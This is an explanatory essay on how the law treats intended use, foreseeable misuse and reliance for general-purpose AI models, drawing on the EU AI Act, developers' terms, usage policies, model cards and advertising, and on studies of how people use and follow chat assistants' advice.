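# Stated intended use and foreseeable reliance: who answers for the uses of general-purpose AI models

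## What intended use, foreseeable use and reliance mean

A general-purpose AI model is one that can carry out many unrelated tasks, such as translating a letter or writing a computer program, and that other companies can build into their own products. Examples include OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini. Developers publish statements of what their models are for and which uses they forbid, but people also use the models for many other purposes. When someone is harmed by a use that the developer never recommended, or that it forbade, a legal question is how much the developer's statement counts. Product law has two older concepts that can help answer it, the use a maker intends and the use a maker ought to foresee.

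Reliance differs from use in that it means acting on a model's output without checking it independently. A parent who asks a chat assistant about a child's fever medicine uses the assistant, but relies on it only if they measure out the dose without first reading the leaflet in the box. Reliance can be misplaced even when the use is proper. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) gives the example of COMPAS, a program sold to American public authorities to score the risk that a defendant would reoffend. Some judges and probation officers used COMPAS for that purpose but mistook its score, which described how often people with a similar record reoffend, for a scientific prediction about the defendant in front of them.

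### Models, systems and roles

A model needs other components before a member of the public can use it as a product. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed academic papers, laws and technical standards and found that their definitions of "model" and "system" were often ambiguous and inconsistent, particularly about where one ends and the other begins. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture (the structure that arranges them). A system is the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes a similar distinction. Its Recital 97, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, states that models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further components, such as a user interface. ChatGPT is therefore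 a system, and GPT-3.5, which once powered it, is a model. The European Commission also classes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, as systems, since they usually have an interface of some kind.

The distinction between a model and the system built on it can decide who is held responsible. In a Chinese case that Sun and colleagues discuss, a court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the underlying model because components they had added to the system had caused the model to produce the material. By contrast, an Italian case concerned a problem in the model itself. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train GPT-3.5, and lifted the ban once OpenAI had added disclosures to the service. The data may still have been in the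 model, where a change to the system could not remove it.

In everyday use, a "developer" is the company that trains a model and releases it or sells access to it. The AI Act defines its own terms, which appear in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act with the July 2026 changes marked. A provider is whoever develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether paid or free. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses a system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. A hospital that gives its doctors a chat assistant is therefore a deployer, but a patient who consults the same assistant at home is not. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to sort thousands of recorded AI incidents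 by who provided or deployed the system.

One company can hold several of these roles. OpenAI provides both GPT models and ChatGPT. A firm that builds a travel-booking assistant on another company's model provides only the assistant. The Act calls such a firm a downstream provider.

### Four kinds of use

The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends that developers look beyond the uses they intend and classify each type of reasonably foreseeable "use, misuse, or abuse", or at least the broad categories. Separating four kinds of use helps in working out who is responsible. One chat assistant, sold for office work and study, can illustrate all four.

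- **Intended:** a student has the assistant summarise an article, which is one of the tasks in the developer's advertising.
- **Unintended but foreseeable:** a widower talks to it every evening for company. The developer neither promoted this nor ruled it out.
- **Forbidden but foreseeable:** a recruiter pastes in forty CVs and interviews the five people the assistant picks, although the usage policy bars automated hiring decisions.
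- **Unforeseeable:** a hiker decides whether the ice on a lake will hold by counting the words in the assistant's answer to a question about something else.

Prohibiting a use tends to weaken any later claim to have been surprised by it, because people only prohibit uses they have thought of. The recruiter's conduct is therefore, if anything, easier to foresee than the widower's. Forbidden uses are not rare either. Allmendinger and colleagues examined incidents of fraud, scams and manipulation and found that in most of them a user or an outsider had misused the AI system, for example to run scam advertisements with faked video on Facebook.

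How foreseeable a use is also depends on how narrowly one describes it. It is obvious that people will ask a chat assistant about their health, but much harder to predict that one of them will receive a particular wrong answer about a particular drug and take the drug. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) argues that with complex models, specific outcomes may be unforeseeable even where the general field of use is foreseeable. Much of the disagreement over developers' responsibility is about whether to use the broad description or the narrow one.

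### How the AI Act defines purpose and misuse

Article 3(12) of the Act defines the "intended purpose" of an AI system as the use the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use". The evidence for that intention is the provider's instructions for use, promotional or sales materials and statements, and technical documentation. Article 3(13) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that is "not in accordance with its intended purpose" but that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Recital 65, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes such behaviour as "readily predictable human behaviour".

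The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe foreseeable misuse as "by definition" a use outside the intended purpose. Whoever writes the purpose therefore also decides what counts as misuse. If a provider describes its assistant as a source of everyday health information, a parent who asks it about fever medicine is using it as intended. If the provider deletes the word "health" from its instructions, advertising and technical documents, the same parent asking the same question is misusing it, even though the software and the danger to the child are unchanged.

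A use outside the intended purpose can still fall under the provider's duties. The provider of a high-risk system, which the Act puts under strict duties because of its purpose, must manage the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse. But the Act does not treat the two equally. Article 3(18) defines a system's "performance" as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, so a poor answer to a question outside that purpose is not poor performance under the Act. Under Recital 65, providers do not need to train a system further specifically to address foreseeable misuse, though the recital encourages them to consider it. And because purpose largely determines whether a system is high-risk, a narrower purpose can take the system out of these duties entirely.

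This freedom is limited because sales material counts alongside the instructions. Under the Commission's draft, excluding a use in the terms of service would not be enough if the rest of the provider's presentation promotes that use.

"Misuse" in the Act also does not imply blame. Article 3(13) covers both the lonely widower and the recruiter who breaks the usage policy, because neither use is in accordance with the intended purpose.

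### Why a product for almost any task strains both definitions

The AI Act took the idea of intended purpose from European product safety law, where it works well. Boine and Rolnick give the example of geotextiles, synthetic fabrics that reinforce or drain ground. A manufacturer must follow one technical standard if it sells the fabric for roads and another if it sells it for dams. The stated purpose determines which tests the fabric has to pass, even when the material is identical.

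A drill is for making holes. People also stir paint with drills and use them without goggles, but a manufacturer could quickly list most of these habits. A drug is intended for a particular condition, dose and class of patient. Doctors may prescribe it for something else, but the manufacturer still knows what substance the patient is taking and roughly what effects to watch for. In both cases, the intended use is specific enough to test the product against, and the foreseeable misuses are mostly close to that use.

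Older AI systems, like the drill, were built for a particular task, and Wang and colleagues call them task-specific. A developer who trains a system to predict which borrowers will default knows the task from the start and can test the system on cases whose outcomes are already known. A general-purpose language model instead practises filling in missing words across a huge quantity of text, and the internal representations it forms are also useful for tasks nobody trained it to do. Its developer therefore has no obvious task to test it on. Benchmarks measure general abilities instead, but Wang and colleagues consider the link between those abilities and performance on a real task often weak.

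Under Article 3(12), the provider of a chat assistant built on such a model has two unattractive options. If it states the purpose broadly, as help with almost anything, hardly any use counts as misuse and testers learn nothing from the statement. If it states the purpose narrowly, much of what customers do every day becomes misuse. Boine and Rolnick point out that GPT-3, a language model without an intended purpose, came out in June 2020, ten months before the Commission published a proposal that relied heavily on intended purposes. EU legislators later added rules for general-purpose AI to a text designed around end uses.

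This may be only a difference in degree, because human-made objects have always had more than one purpose, intended and unintended. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) notes this as a standing puzzle. Ferrario proposes more precise, testable reporting of intended purpose, including for generative systems. The *AI Risk Atlas* (2025), IBM's catalogue of AI risks, similarly lists an incomplete definition of usage as a risk in its own right, because without a complete one it is hard to tell which other risks matter. Such precision is realistic for the travel-booking assistant, but for an assistant marketed as one that will attempt anything, it would require either a very long list of uses or a different product.

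### Liability and regulation

Liability means paying for harm after it has happened. An injured person, or their family, brings a claim, and a court decides whether the maker owes compensation. Regulation imposes duties before any harm, and a public authority can enforce them even if nobody has been hurt. The AI Act is regulation, and Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* describes its rules as advance controls that make providers anticipate reasonably foreseeable misuse. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the Act regulates systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. A company that breaks the Act may be fined, but the fine does not compensate the person who was harmed. Compensation comes from product liability law and other rules on damages.

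To judge foreseeability, a court looks back at one injury and one use, both already known, and asks whether the maker should have anticipated them. The risk is hindsight bias, since an accident looks likelier once it has occurred. A provider preparing for regulation has to consider every use in advance, a task that may be impossible to complete for a general-purpose product.

Wang and colleagues call foreseeability a "bedrock limitation to legal liability in most instances". They connect it to a general reluctance to hold makers of general-purpose tools liable for what others do with them. For example, people don't sue the inventor of the telephone over a crime that callers planned on it. The comparison fits the fraudster who brings a criminal plan to a chat assistant better than it fits the parent with the feverish child, because the assistant writes the answer the parent acts on, while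 a telephone only carries the callers' own words. Wang and colleagues don't conclude that model developers should be exempt from liability, since developers can still control the systems they release. In product cases, American courts have moved from asking what use the maker intended towards asking what use it could foresee.

Liability is a weak remedy for catastrophic or irreversible harm, because compensation may repair nothing. This is the strongest reason for duties that apply before harm occurs.

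### Disclaimers, warnings and safeguards

A developer that foresees a dangerous use can respond with words, in a disclaimer or a warning, or with a safeguard in the product's design. In the fever medicine example, a disclaimer is a clause in the terms of service stating that the assistant does not give medical advice and that the developer accepts no liability. It is meant to settle who bears the loss, and it does not make a wrong dose less likely unless the parent reads it and reconsiders. A warning tells the parent that children's doses depend on weight and advises checking the leaflet or asking a pharmacist before giving any. It can prevent harm, but only if the parent notices, understands and follows it. A safeguard changes what the assistant does. For example, the assistant might decline to name a dose until it knows the child's age and weight, which protects even a parent who reads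 neither the disclaimer nor the warning.

The categories overlap in practice. For example, a notice under the text box that the assistant can make mistakes is worded as a disclaimer but also serves as a warning, though a rather weak one because it names no particular danger.

In *Navigating Uncertainties* (2025), an interview study of people who publish generative models on open-source platforms, one developer wanted a licence under which the owner takes no responsibility for what others do with the model. The developer also thought that documentation "doesn't prevent any risk" and that the risk lies mainly with whoever uses the model. That criticism of documentation is fair for disclaimers but too sweeping for warnings, which at least give a careful person something to act on.

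The AI Act relies heavily on information passed down the supply chain. Under Recital 65, the provider of a high-risk system should describe in the instructions for use any foreseeable circumstances, including misuse, that may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) states that the deployer's main duty concerning misuse is to take measures to ensure that people follow those instructions when using the system. However, the Act addresses the instructions to deployers, who do not include the parent at home.

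A provider can no longer rely only on its statement of intended use when a system can generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned the sale of systems made to generate either. The ban also covers a system whose design makes such output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, unless the provider has built in "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures" to prevent it.

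## How developers state what their models are for

Developers describe the uses of their models in usage policies, terms of service, model cards and advertising. Different departments write these for different readers, and someone who reads two of them can form different ideas of the same product.

| | Who writes it | Who mostly reads it | Whom it binds | How it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
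| **Terms of service** | The developer's lawyers | Business customers' lawyers, few consumers | The developer and whoever accepts the terms | The developer can close an account, and either side can go to court or arbitration |
| **Usage policy** | Policy and safety staff | Companies that build products on the model | Users, if the terms or licence include it | Monitoring, blocked answers, suspension |
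| **Model card or system card** | The team that built and tested the model | Engineers, researchers, regulators | Normally nobody | It informs, and EU law requires some documentation of this kind |
| **Advertising** | Marketing staff and executives | The general public | The developer, through consumer protection law | Regulators and customers can act against misleading claims |

### Terms of service

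Terms of service are the contract between the company and the user, who typically accepts them when opening an account and seldom reads them. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) compared the terms of six consumer chat services: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat. They used the 21 documents that applied to a consumer in the EU on 6 November 2025. For each service, two people separately answered a list of 59 questions. Their answers conflicted in 29 places, and in 57 more only one of them had found anything to report. A team member with experience of legal texts then settled each discrepancy with the pair. Even researchers looking for particular clauses evidently found these documents hard to read, so an ordinary customer is unlikely to understand them.

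All six companies made the user solely responsible for the output and liable for it, particularly if a third party complains. None promised accurate answers. Pandit and colleagues consider this responsibility unworkable because the user controls only part of what produces an answer. The company trains the model and adds hidden instructions to whatever the user types. A parent who asks about fever medicine can reword the question but can't inspect or change the training or the hidden instructions.

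The study also found that none of the six contracts described what the service was suitable or designed for. They listed only prohibited inputs and outputs, so a reader has to infer the intended use from what is not prohibited, which is almost everything. However, the researchers examined only contractual documents, and companies do sometimes describe intended uses elsewhere.

Terms for programming tools follow a similar pattern. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) examined 14 policy documents for nine coding assistants, last accessed in February 2026. Two researchers independently sorted the clauses by subject, including ownership and liability. They found that the companies generally gave users the rights in the generated code and made them responsible for whether it works and is lawful. OpenAI required users to evaluate output for accuracy, with human review where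 appropriate. Anthropic capped its total liability at $100 or the amount the customer had paid, whichever was greater. Replit and Cursor, two makers of coding tools, also required users to indemnify them, which means covering the company's losses if someone else makes a claim against it.

Treude objects that such terms treat whatever an AI agent does as the user's own act, no matter how much it does unsupervised. A programmer who leaves an agent running overnight carries the same responsibility under the contract as one who approves every line and so has a chance to catch mistakes.

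These contracts bind only the people who accept them, and the child with the fever did not. Courts can also refuse to enforce a term. Under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive, a term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. Pandit and colleagues argue that several of the terms they read may be unfair by this definition, though this is their reading of the directive, not a court's.

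### Usage policies

A usage policy today lists forbidden uses and sometimes sets conditions on permitted ones. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) goes back to early 2021, when OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 mainly to companies and reviewed their applications individually. At the time, its guidelines listed both uses it disallowed and uses it would almost always approve. In one early entry, OpenAI clarified that customers could not build tools to generate tweets or Instagram posts.

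OpenAI stopped making companies wait for approval in October 2022. In November it dropped the requirement to register applications and turned to monitoring for violations. ChatGPT came out three weeks later. Reviewing each use in advance is realistic when a company can describe its product, but it could hardly have worked for a public chat assistant, where any question may be a new use. Prior approval survives for a few purposes. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required it for services that give third parties direct access to its models and for national security, intelligence and law enforcement work.

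Everyone else uses the model first and faces consequences later, if at all. Under its *Usage Policy*, Anthropic monitors use and may warn users, slow or limit their access, or close their accounts. Automatic safeguards may also block an answer, though Anthropic notes that a block alone doesn't mean the user broke a rule. These sanctions make sense against a fraudster, who loses a tool, but they do much less for someone who relied on a bad answer about their own health. Closing that person's account would come too late to help and would punish them for being hurt.

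### Rules on professional advice

On 29 October 2025 OpenAI adopted a single set of *Usage policies* for all its products. It banned the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional was suitably involved, and gave law and medicine as examples. The ban did not change what ChatGPT would answer. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a note from the American law firm Baker Donelson, says that people could still ask it for legal, medical and financial advice, and that the revision was essentially an attempt to limit liability. Lawyers interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* also saw it as shifting responsibility to users. One of them, Brenda Leong of ZwillGen, thought that people bear some of that responsibility and need to understand that the machine is not their lawyer or doctor.

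The 2025 wording was unclear about whom it applied to. When a parent asks ChatGPT how much medicine to give a particular child, ChatGPT provides the advice and the parent receives it. If asking counted as using the service for the "provision" of advice, the parent broke the rules by asking an ordinary question, and ChatGPT helped break them by answering.

The version in force since 20 November 2026 removes most of this doubt. OpenAI now forbids people to build or offer AI tools that give *others* tailored advice of a kind that requires a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. It also forbids them to suggest that the AI itself holds professional credentials. The parent who asks about their own child is not offering a tool to others, so this rule does not apply to them. The closest entry in OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), a short summary for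 users, is a clarification of the requirements for high-stakes uses. The change deserves more notice, because if someone comes to harm after asking a medical question for themselves, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that the question itself violated this part of its policy.

The new rule also applies to OpenAI's customers but not to OpenAI itself, because the policy governs only the people who use OpenAI's services. A start-up that builds a medication adviser on a GPT model must involve a professional, while ChatGPT can answer the same questions without one.

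Anthropic permits more but attaches conditions. Its policy names eleven high-risk areas, including law, medicine, finance, credit, insurance, housing and employment. In these areas, a qualified person with authority to change the model's recommendation must review it before it reaches "an individual who might rely on it" or takes effect as a decision. The individual must also be told that AI was used. The policy exempts general information and help in understanding a diagnosis that a qualified person has already given. For example, a recommended dose of fever medicine for a particular child needs review, but an explanation of how the medicine works doesn't.

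Anthropic's rule is unusual because it depends on reliance as well as the subject of the conversation. It suits a clinic or an online pharmacy, which stands between the model and the patient and can have a pharmacist check the dose. It is much less suited to a parent who asks Claude directly. The policy applies to anyone who submits a question, so read literally, it would require the parent to find a pharmacist to check the answer. The requirement is probably meant for people who pass advice on to others, as OpenAI's now clearly is, but the text leaves this unclear.

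Whether a developer bans a use or allows it on conditions also matters to the recruiter with the forty CVs. Anthropic allows AI to rank candidates if a qualified person meaningfully reviews the result and the candidates are told about the AI. OpenAI forbids automating high-stakes employment actions without human review. Glancing at the assistant's five picks would probably satisfy neither company, although both let the recruiter judge how much review is enough.

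Google's rule on automation resembles OpenAI's. Its Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, as revised in December 2024, bars automated decisions that materially harm people's rights in fields such as employment, healthcare and finance, unless a human supervises them. Meta's policy for its downloadable Llama models forbids the unlicensed practice of professions, including law, medicine and finance. This adds little to existing law, which already punishes unlicensed practice. For Meta's own AI services, TechRound (2026) quotes separate terms on medical, psychological, financial and legal advice.

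Microsoft relies more on telling users not to depend on the product. In its consumer terms for Copilot, its chat assistant, Microsoft (2025) tells people to check information before they act and not to rely on Copilot for anything important, but it doesn't prohibit asking for professional advice. According to Digital Trends, an earlier revision of Microsoft's general services agreement stated that its AI services were not substitutes for professional advice. Microsoft also disclaimed responsibility for any decision someone made based on information from its health bots.

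### Rules on emotional support

Companies have written much less about emotional uses. OpenAI prohibits promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm and disordered eating. Anthropic has similar prohibitions and counts assessing, diagnosing or treating a mental health condition as high-risk, but exempts education about stress and sleep. These rules do not prevent a lonely widower from talking to an assistant every evening, and a company would probably struggle to write one that did without also banning friendly conversation.

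Microsoft comes close to inviting people to use Copilot for emotional support. Its 2025 terms include the greeting "Welcome to Copilot, your personal AI companion!" In a transparency note for individual users, Microsoft (2026) acknowledged that people may perceive AI as empathetic and advised anyone with depression or thoughts of self-harm to seek professional help. The advice is sensible, and it also shows that Microsoft expects some users to turn to Copilot when they are in distress.

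### Model cards and system cards

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, mostly at Google, introduced the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They proposed that every trained model should come with a short document covering matters such as its test results, training data and ethical risks. One section, "Intended Use", was to name the model's primary uses, primary users and out-of-scope uses. They compared the out-of-scope part to warning labels on toys.

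One example was the card for a model that detects smiles in photographs. It listed uses such as finding smiling pictures in an album or describing photographs to blind people. It also ruled out detecting emotions, because the people who labelled the training images had recorded how faces looked, not what anyone felt. This is a good statement of intended use because it warns against a specific mistake and explains the reason. It was also easy to write, because the model did only one thing.

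Model cards have since become nearly universal among open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing them, on 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 had a model card, 425 stated a licence and 376 had some field about safety. Only 106, or 21.2%, referred to a usage policy.

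That last figure leaves out the Qwen models of the Chinese company Alibaba, which made up 19.2% of the sample. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, but neither the cards nor the licences mention it. Including those models would nearly double the share, to about 40%. Because people can't follow a policy they don't know about, leaving the models out is reasonable if the question is what someone downloading the model would learn.

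The quality of the cards is a separate problem. Chae and colleagues searched them for words connected with safety, which shows whether a card mentions a risk but not how well it explains it. Even by this lenient measure, heavily downloaded models had no fuller documentation than others. Many safety sections offered only a general caution that the model may produce harmful content, which is less useful than the 2019 card for the smile detector. Chae and colleagues criticise such cautions because they do not describe how the developer tested the model, how it failed or under what conditions its safeguards stop working.

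A usage policy for an open-weight model also has little force. More than 60% of the 500 models carried permissive licences such as Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that grants broad rights to use, modify and redistribute. A separate page of forbidden uses can't easily take back rights that the licence has given. American courts have also been sceptical of terms that a website links to but doesn't require anyone to accept. Meta avoids these difficulties by building its rules into the Llama licence. But Meta can't see what people do with a model on their own computers, so it often can't tell that someone has broken the rules, and it has no account to suspend if it finds out.

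Developers that keep their models on their own servers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, publish longer documents that they usually call system cards. These mostly report tests of the model and the safeguards around it for dangerous capabilities and unwanted behaviour. They are valuable to researchers, but Pandit and colleagues do not think it reasonable to expect consumers to judge a service from such technical documents.

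Microsoft's transparency note for Copilot, written for ordinary users, has a section headed "Intended uses". It gives eleven examples, including writing poems, doing research, comparing products, analysing files and sending email. It introduces them with the general statement that Copilot helps people answer questions, generate content and complete tasks, which covers almost anything a person might type. The smile detector's card could exclude emotion detection because its authors knew what the training labels meant, but a general-purpose assistant has no equally obvious limit.

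Microsoft also says in the note that good performance broadly means "that the application performs as users expect". The AI Act instead measures performance against the provider's intended purpose. Microsoft's measure therefore depends heavily on what shapes users' expectations, and most people form theirs from advertising long before they see a transparency note.

### Advertising

In January 2026, ten weeks after it adopted the rule on tailored licensed advice, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate part of ChatGPT for health questions where users can connect their medical records and data from fitness apps. OpenAI said it was meant to support medical care, not replace it, and was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Soon afterwards, Anthropic let American subscribers connect lab results and health records to Claude. Google had already begun offering a health coach built on Gemini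 in its Fitbit app.

These launches do not openly contradict the companies' rules. Explaining a blood test is different from diagnosing a disease, and Anthropic's policy makes much the same distinction. But the distinction is hard to maintain in a conversation. A woman who asks what her cholesterol result means may next ask whether she should worry, and then whether she can stop taking her tablets. The last question is about treatment, and access to her medical records has made the product's answers more personal and probably more convincing. A company that invites people to connect their records can't easily claim that it did not expect questions about treatment.

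Executives' statements can also widen a model's apparent purpose. In May 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the newsletter *Stratechery* that people without a human therapist would have an AI. Someone who heard this and confided in Meta's chatbot would reasonably think that the company welcomed such conversations, regardless of its terms on psychological advice. A forecast in an interview is weaker evidence of intended purpose under the AI Act than an advertisement for a therapy product, but it still shows what the company expected.

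The most widely mocked contrast between terms and advertising involved Microsoft. In spring 2026 people on social media noticed a line in the Copilot terms of October 2025: "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only." Android Authority compared it with an advertisement in which Copilot helps a business come up with new strategies. The comparison is a little unfair, because the terms do not normally apply to Microsoft 365 Copilot, a separately branded version for work, and a firm that bought that version probably never agreed to the line. Consumers did agree to it, but for them the description was plainly wrong, since the same document sets out terms for shopping through Copilot and for having it carry out tasks on the user's behalf.

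Microsoft responded that the phrase was "legacy language" from Copilot's beginnings as a search companion in Bing, according to ITPro's *'That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today'*. A spokesperson promised to change it at the next update. The explanation is only partly convincing, because ITPro found that versions going back to 2023 described the service as "for entertainment purposes", without the word "only". Microsoft rewrote and reorganised the terms in October 2025, and at some point the disclaimer became stricter even as the product became more capable.

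Later documents move away from the phrase but do not show that Microsoft has withdrawn it. Microsoft's (2026) summary of changes to its general services agreement from 30 September 2026 lists a new name for the Copilot section and a clarification of which versions the agreement covers. That agreement is separate from the Copilot terms, so the summary does not settle whether the phrase is still in those terms. The transparency note of November 2026 certainly describes a different product. Its list of intended uses includes poems and jokes but is mostly about work, study and errands.

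Other companies' disclaimers are less striking but have a similar effect. ITPro found that both OpenAI and xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, told users not to treat output as their only source of truth or as a substitute for professional advice. This is better than calling a product entertainment, because users can follow it by checking a second source. But they still have to do the checking that the product is advertised as saving them.

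Advertising can bind a company even when its contract disclaims everything. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, brought a case against DoNotPay, which had sold its service as a "robot lawyer". The commission alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer, and the company agreed to pay $193,000. A developer that advertises a general-purpose model as help with "anything" makes a less specific claim than DoNotPay did, and one that is much harder to prove false.

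European consumer law also treats advertising as one influence on a person's decision to start or stop using a service. Pandit and colleagues point out that companies market chat assistants both as general-purpose tools and for particular tasks, so consumers are likely to assume that the company designed the service for those tasks. They think the law has not yet established how this applies to generative AI.

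### Why companies advertise broadly and contract narrowly

A company that advertises its product broadly attracts people with many different needs, and a narrow contract limits what the company owes when the product serves one of those needs badly. The contract also gives the company grounds to close accounts and, in some cases, an indemnity against third-party claims. If a user comes to harm, the company can argue that the user broke the rules, as OpenAI has done in court. Adding a sentence to the terms takes almost no work, while a safeguard takes engineering work and makes the product refuse some questions it would have answered well.

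Developers also have good reasons to describe their models' uses broadly. The models help with so many tasks that nobody, including the developer, could list them all. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer may benefit greatly from a clear explanation of an eviction notice, but might never learn that a model could provide one if the company advertised only the uses it had thoroughly tested.

There are also arguments for the narrow contract. The developer does not know who is asking, what they have left out or what they will do with the answer. Many countries allow only licensed people to practise law or medicine, so a developer has good reason to stop its customers from selling unlicensed advice. A company that offers a service free, or for a small monthly fee, would have to charge much more or refuse many more questions if it accepted the liability of a medical practice towards every user.

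These reasons support some clauses better than others. Licensing law justifies OpenAI's rule about tools that advise other people. Not knowing a user's circumstances is a good reason to urge them to check an answer. Neither reason justifies telling people not to rely on a product for anything important while advertising it for important things. A company that does this knows what it is encouraging people to do, and the contract mainly determines who pays if it goes wrong.

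Some business contracts suggest that developers can accept more of this risk when they have a reason to. Treude found that OpenAI indemnifies enterprise customers against certain claims over output, as long as they have not disabled or ignored the relevant citation, filtering or safety features. This condition is fair because it ties the indemnity to the customer's care. The six consumer services that Pandit and colleagues studied accepted no liability for output, although a consumer is usually less able than a business to check an answer or bear the loss if it is wrong.

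## How people rely on the models, and whether warnings change it

### What people use chat assistants for

Developers keep records of conversations with their assistants, and some publish studies based on these records. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) covers the period from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 to July 2025, when about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. OpenAI economists and David Deming of Harvard carried out the study using 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. They used a language model to sort the messages by topic and found that the share unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70%.

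Practical guidance was the largest category, at 28% of messages. It includes tutoring, how-to advice, and a topic that combines health with fitness, beauty and self-care, so there is no separate figure for medical questions. Only 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection, but that comes to nearly 50 million a day, given that the more than 260 million daily messages about learning were roughly a tenth of the total.

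In 2025, Anthropic also found that emotional uses made up a small share of conversations with Claude. It took a random sample of 4,459,238 conversations from free and paid personal accounts and looked for "affective" ones, in which people sought support such as counselling, coaching, companionship or romantic roleplay to meet an emotional or psychological need. ForkLog's news report on the study, *The Overstated Popularity of AI Emotional Support*, puts these at 2.9% of conversations, and companionship and roleplay at less than 0.5%. These percentages don't show how much any one person depends on the assistant. A widower who keeps a single conversation going for months may count once, the same as someone who asks how to word an apology.

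*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) covers personal guidance more broadly, meaning conversations in which people ask what they should do in their own lives. The study started from a million conversations held in March and April, or about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. Roughly 6% sought guidance. Of these, 27% concerned health and wellness, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance. Legal questions were less common, but some had high stakes, such as how to immigrate. Health guidance therefore accounted for about one conversation in sixty. The total share of health questions must be higher, because the definition of guidance excludes requests for general facts.

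Anthropic also ran studies designed by outside teams at Stanford and Oxford, each on about 250,000 Claude conversations from April and May 2026. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* reports that the Stanford team rated 12% of conversations with an actionable task as high-stakes, meaning the work could have substantial professional, legal, financial or personal consequences. For legal and financial guidance, the figure was nearly a quarter.

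These shares depend on how the researchers defined their categories and how accurately software applied them. Claude's users are also not typical of the public. But even rough figures are enough to show that people regularly bring serious personal decisions to products sold for general use.

### What a developer can foresee

A developer can foresee some uses before it has any customers. A model that can explain how drugs interact will attract questions about drugs. The interface also matters, because users can type any question into an empty text box, while a tax program with fixed fields accepts only what belongs in a tax return. The developer also decides what the assistant refuses. A developer that trained its assistant to refuse questions about making weapons, but lets it answer a parent who asks for a dose of fever medicine, could have trained it to refuse that question too.

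Advertising adds to this, as the invitations to connect medical records did. The developer may also know why its customers turn to AI. Anthropic found people telling Claude that they had done so because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. A developer that knows this can't assume that everyone who is told to see a doctor will see one.

The best evidence is the developer's own logs, because they show what people do. Anthropic (2026) tracks the daily share of personal conversations and can see it rise at weekends. Logs can also narrow the gap that Wang and colleagues describe between a foreseeable field of use and its specific outcomes. Anthropic's guidance study found questions about medication dosage and infant care. A company with that finding can foresee health questions as specific as a parent asking how much medicine to give a baby, even if it can't predict a wrong answer.

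In the same study, Anthropic states that Claude "is not designed to provide medical guidance or professional care". A year earlier, Anthropic said much the same about emotional support while measuring how often people sought it. Neither such a statement nor a prohibition makes the use less foreseeable.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing such studies, but doing so also creates an incentive for companies not to examine their logs, because a company that never looks has less to explain after an accident. Still, published findings reach other developers, including those who have no logs to study because their models run on customers' own computers.

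Logs are much weaker evidence of reliance, because the conversation usually ends before the person acts. In Anthropic's study, 22% of people mentioned they had sought help elsewhere, such as from family or a professional. The transcripts did not show whether Claude had changed anyone's mind.

### How often people follow the advice

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, randomly assigned 2,302 British adults to nine groups. People in eight of the groups spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, while the ninth group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of people in the advice groups said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group.

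People followed health advice more often (73.0%) than career advice (64.8%). They were about as likely to follow advice with serious consequences as advice with trivial ones. Those with the most severe problems were the most hesitant, but 62% of them still reported doing what the model suggested. Giving the model personal details about the user raised the overall rate of following advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The increase is small but relevant, because companies now encourage people to connect their health records.

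These figures are self-reported, and nearly all the advice was harmless. Software screened every answer, and even without the screening only 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen anything potentially harmful. The trial is good evidence that people act on ordinary advice, but it did not test whether they would act on bad advice.

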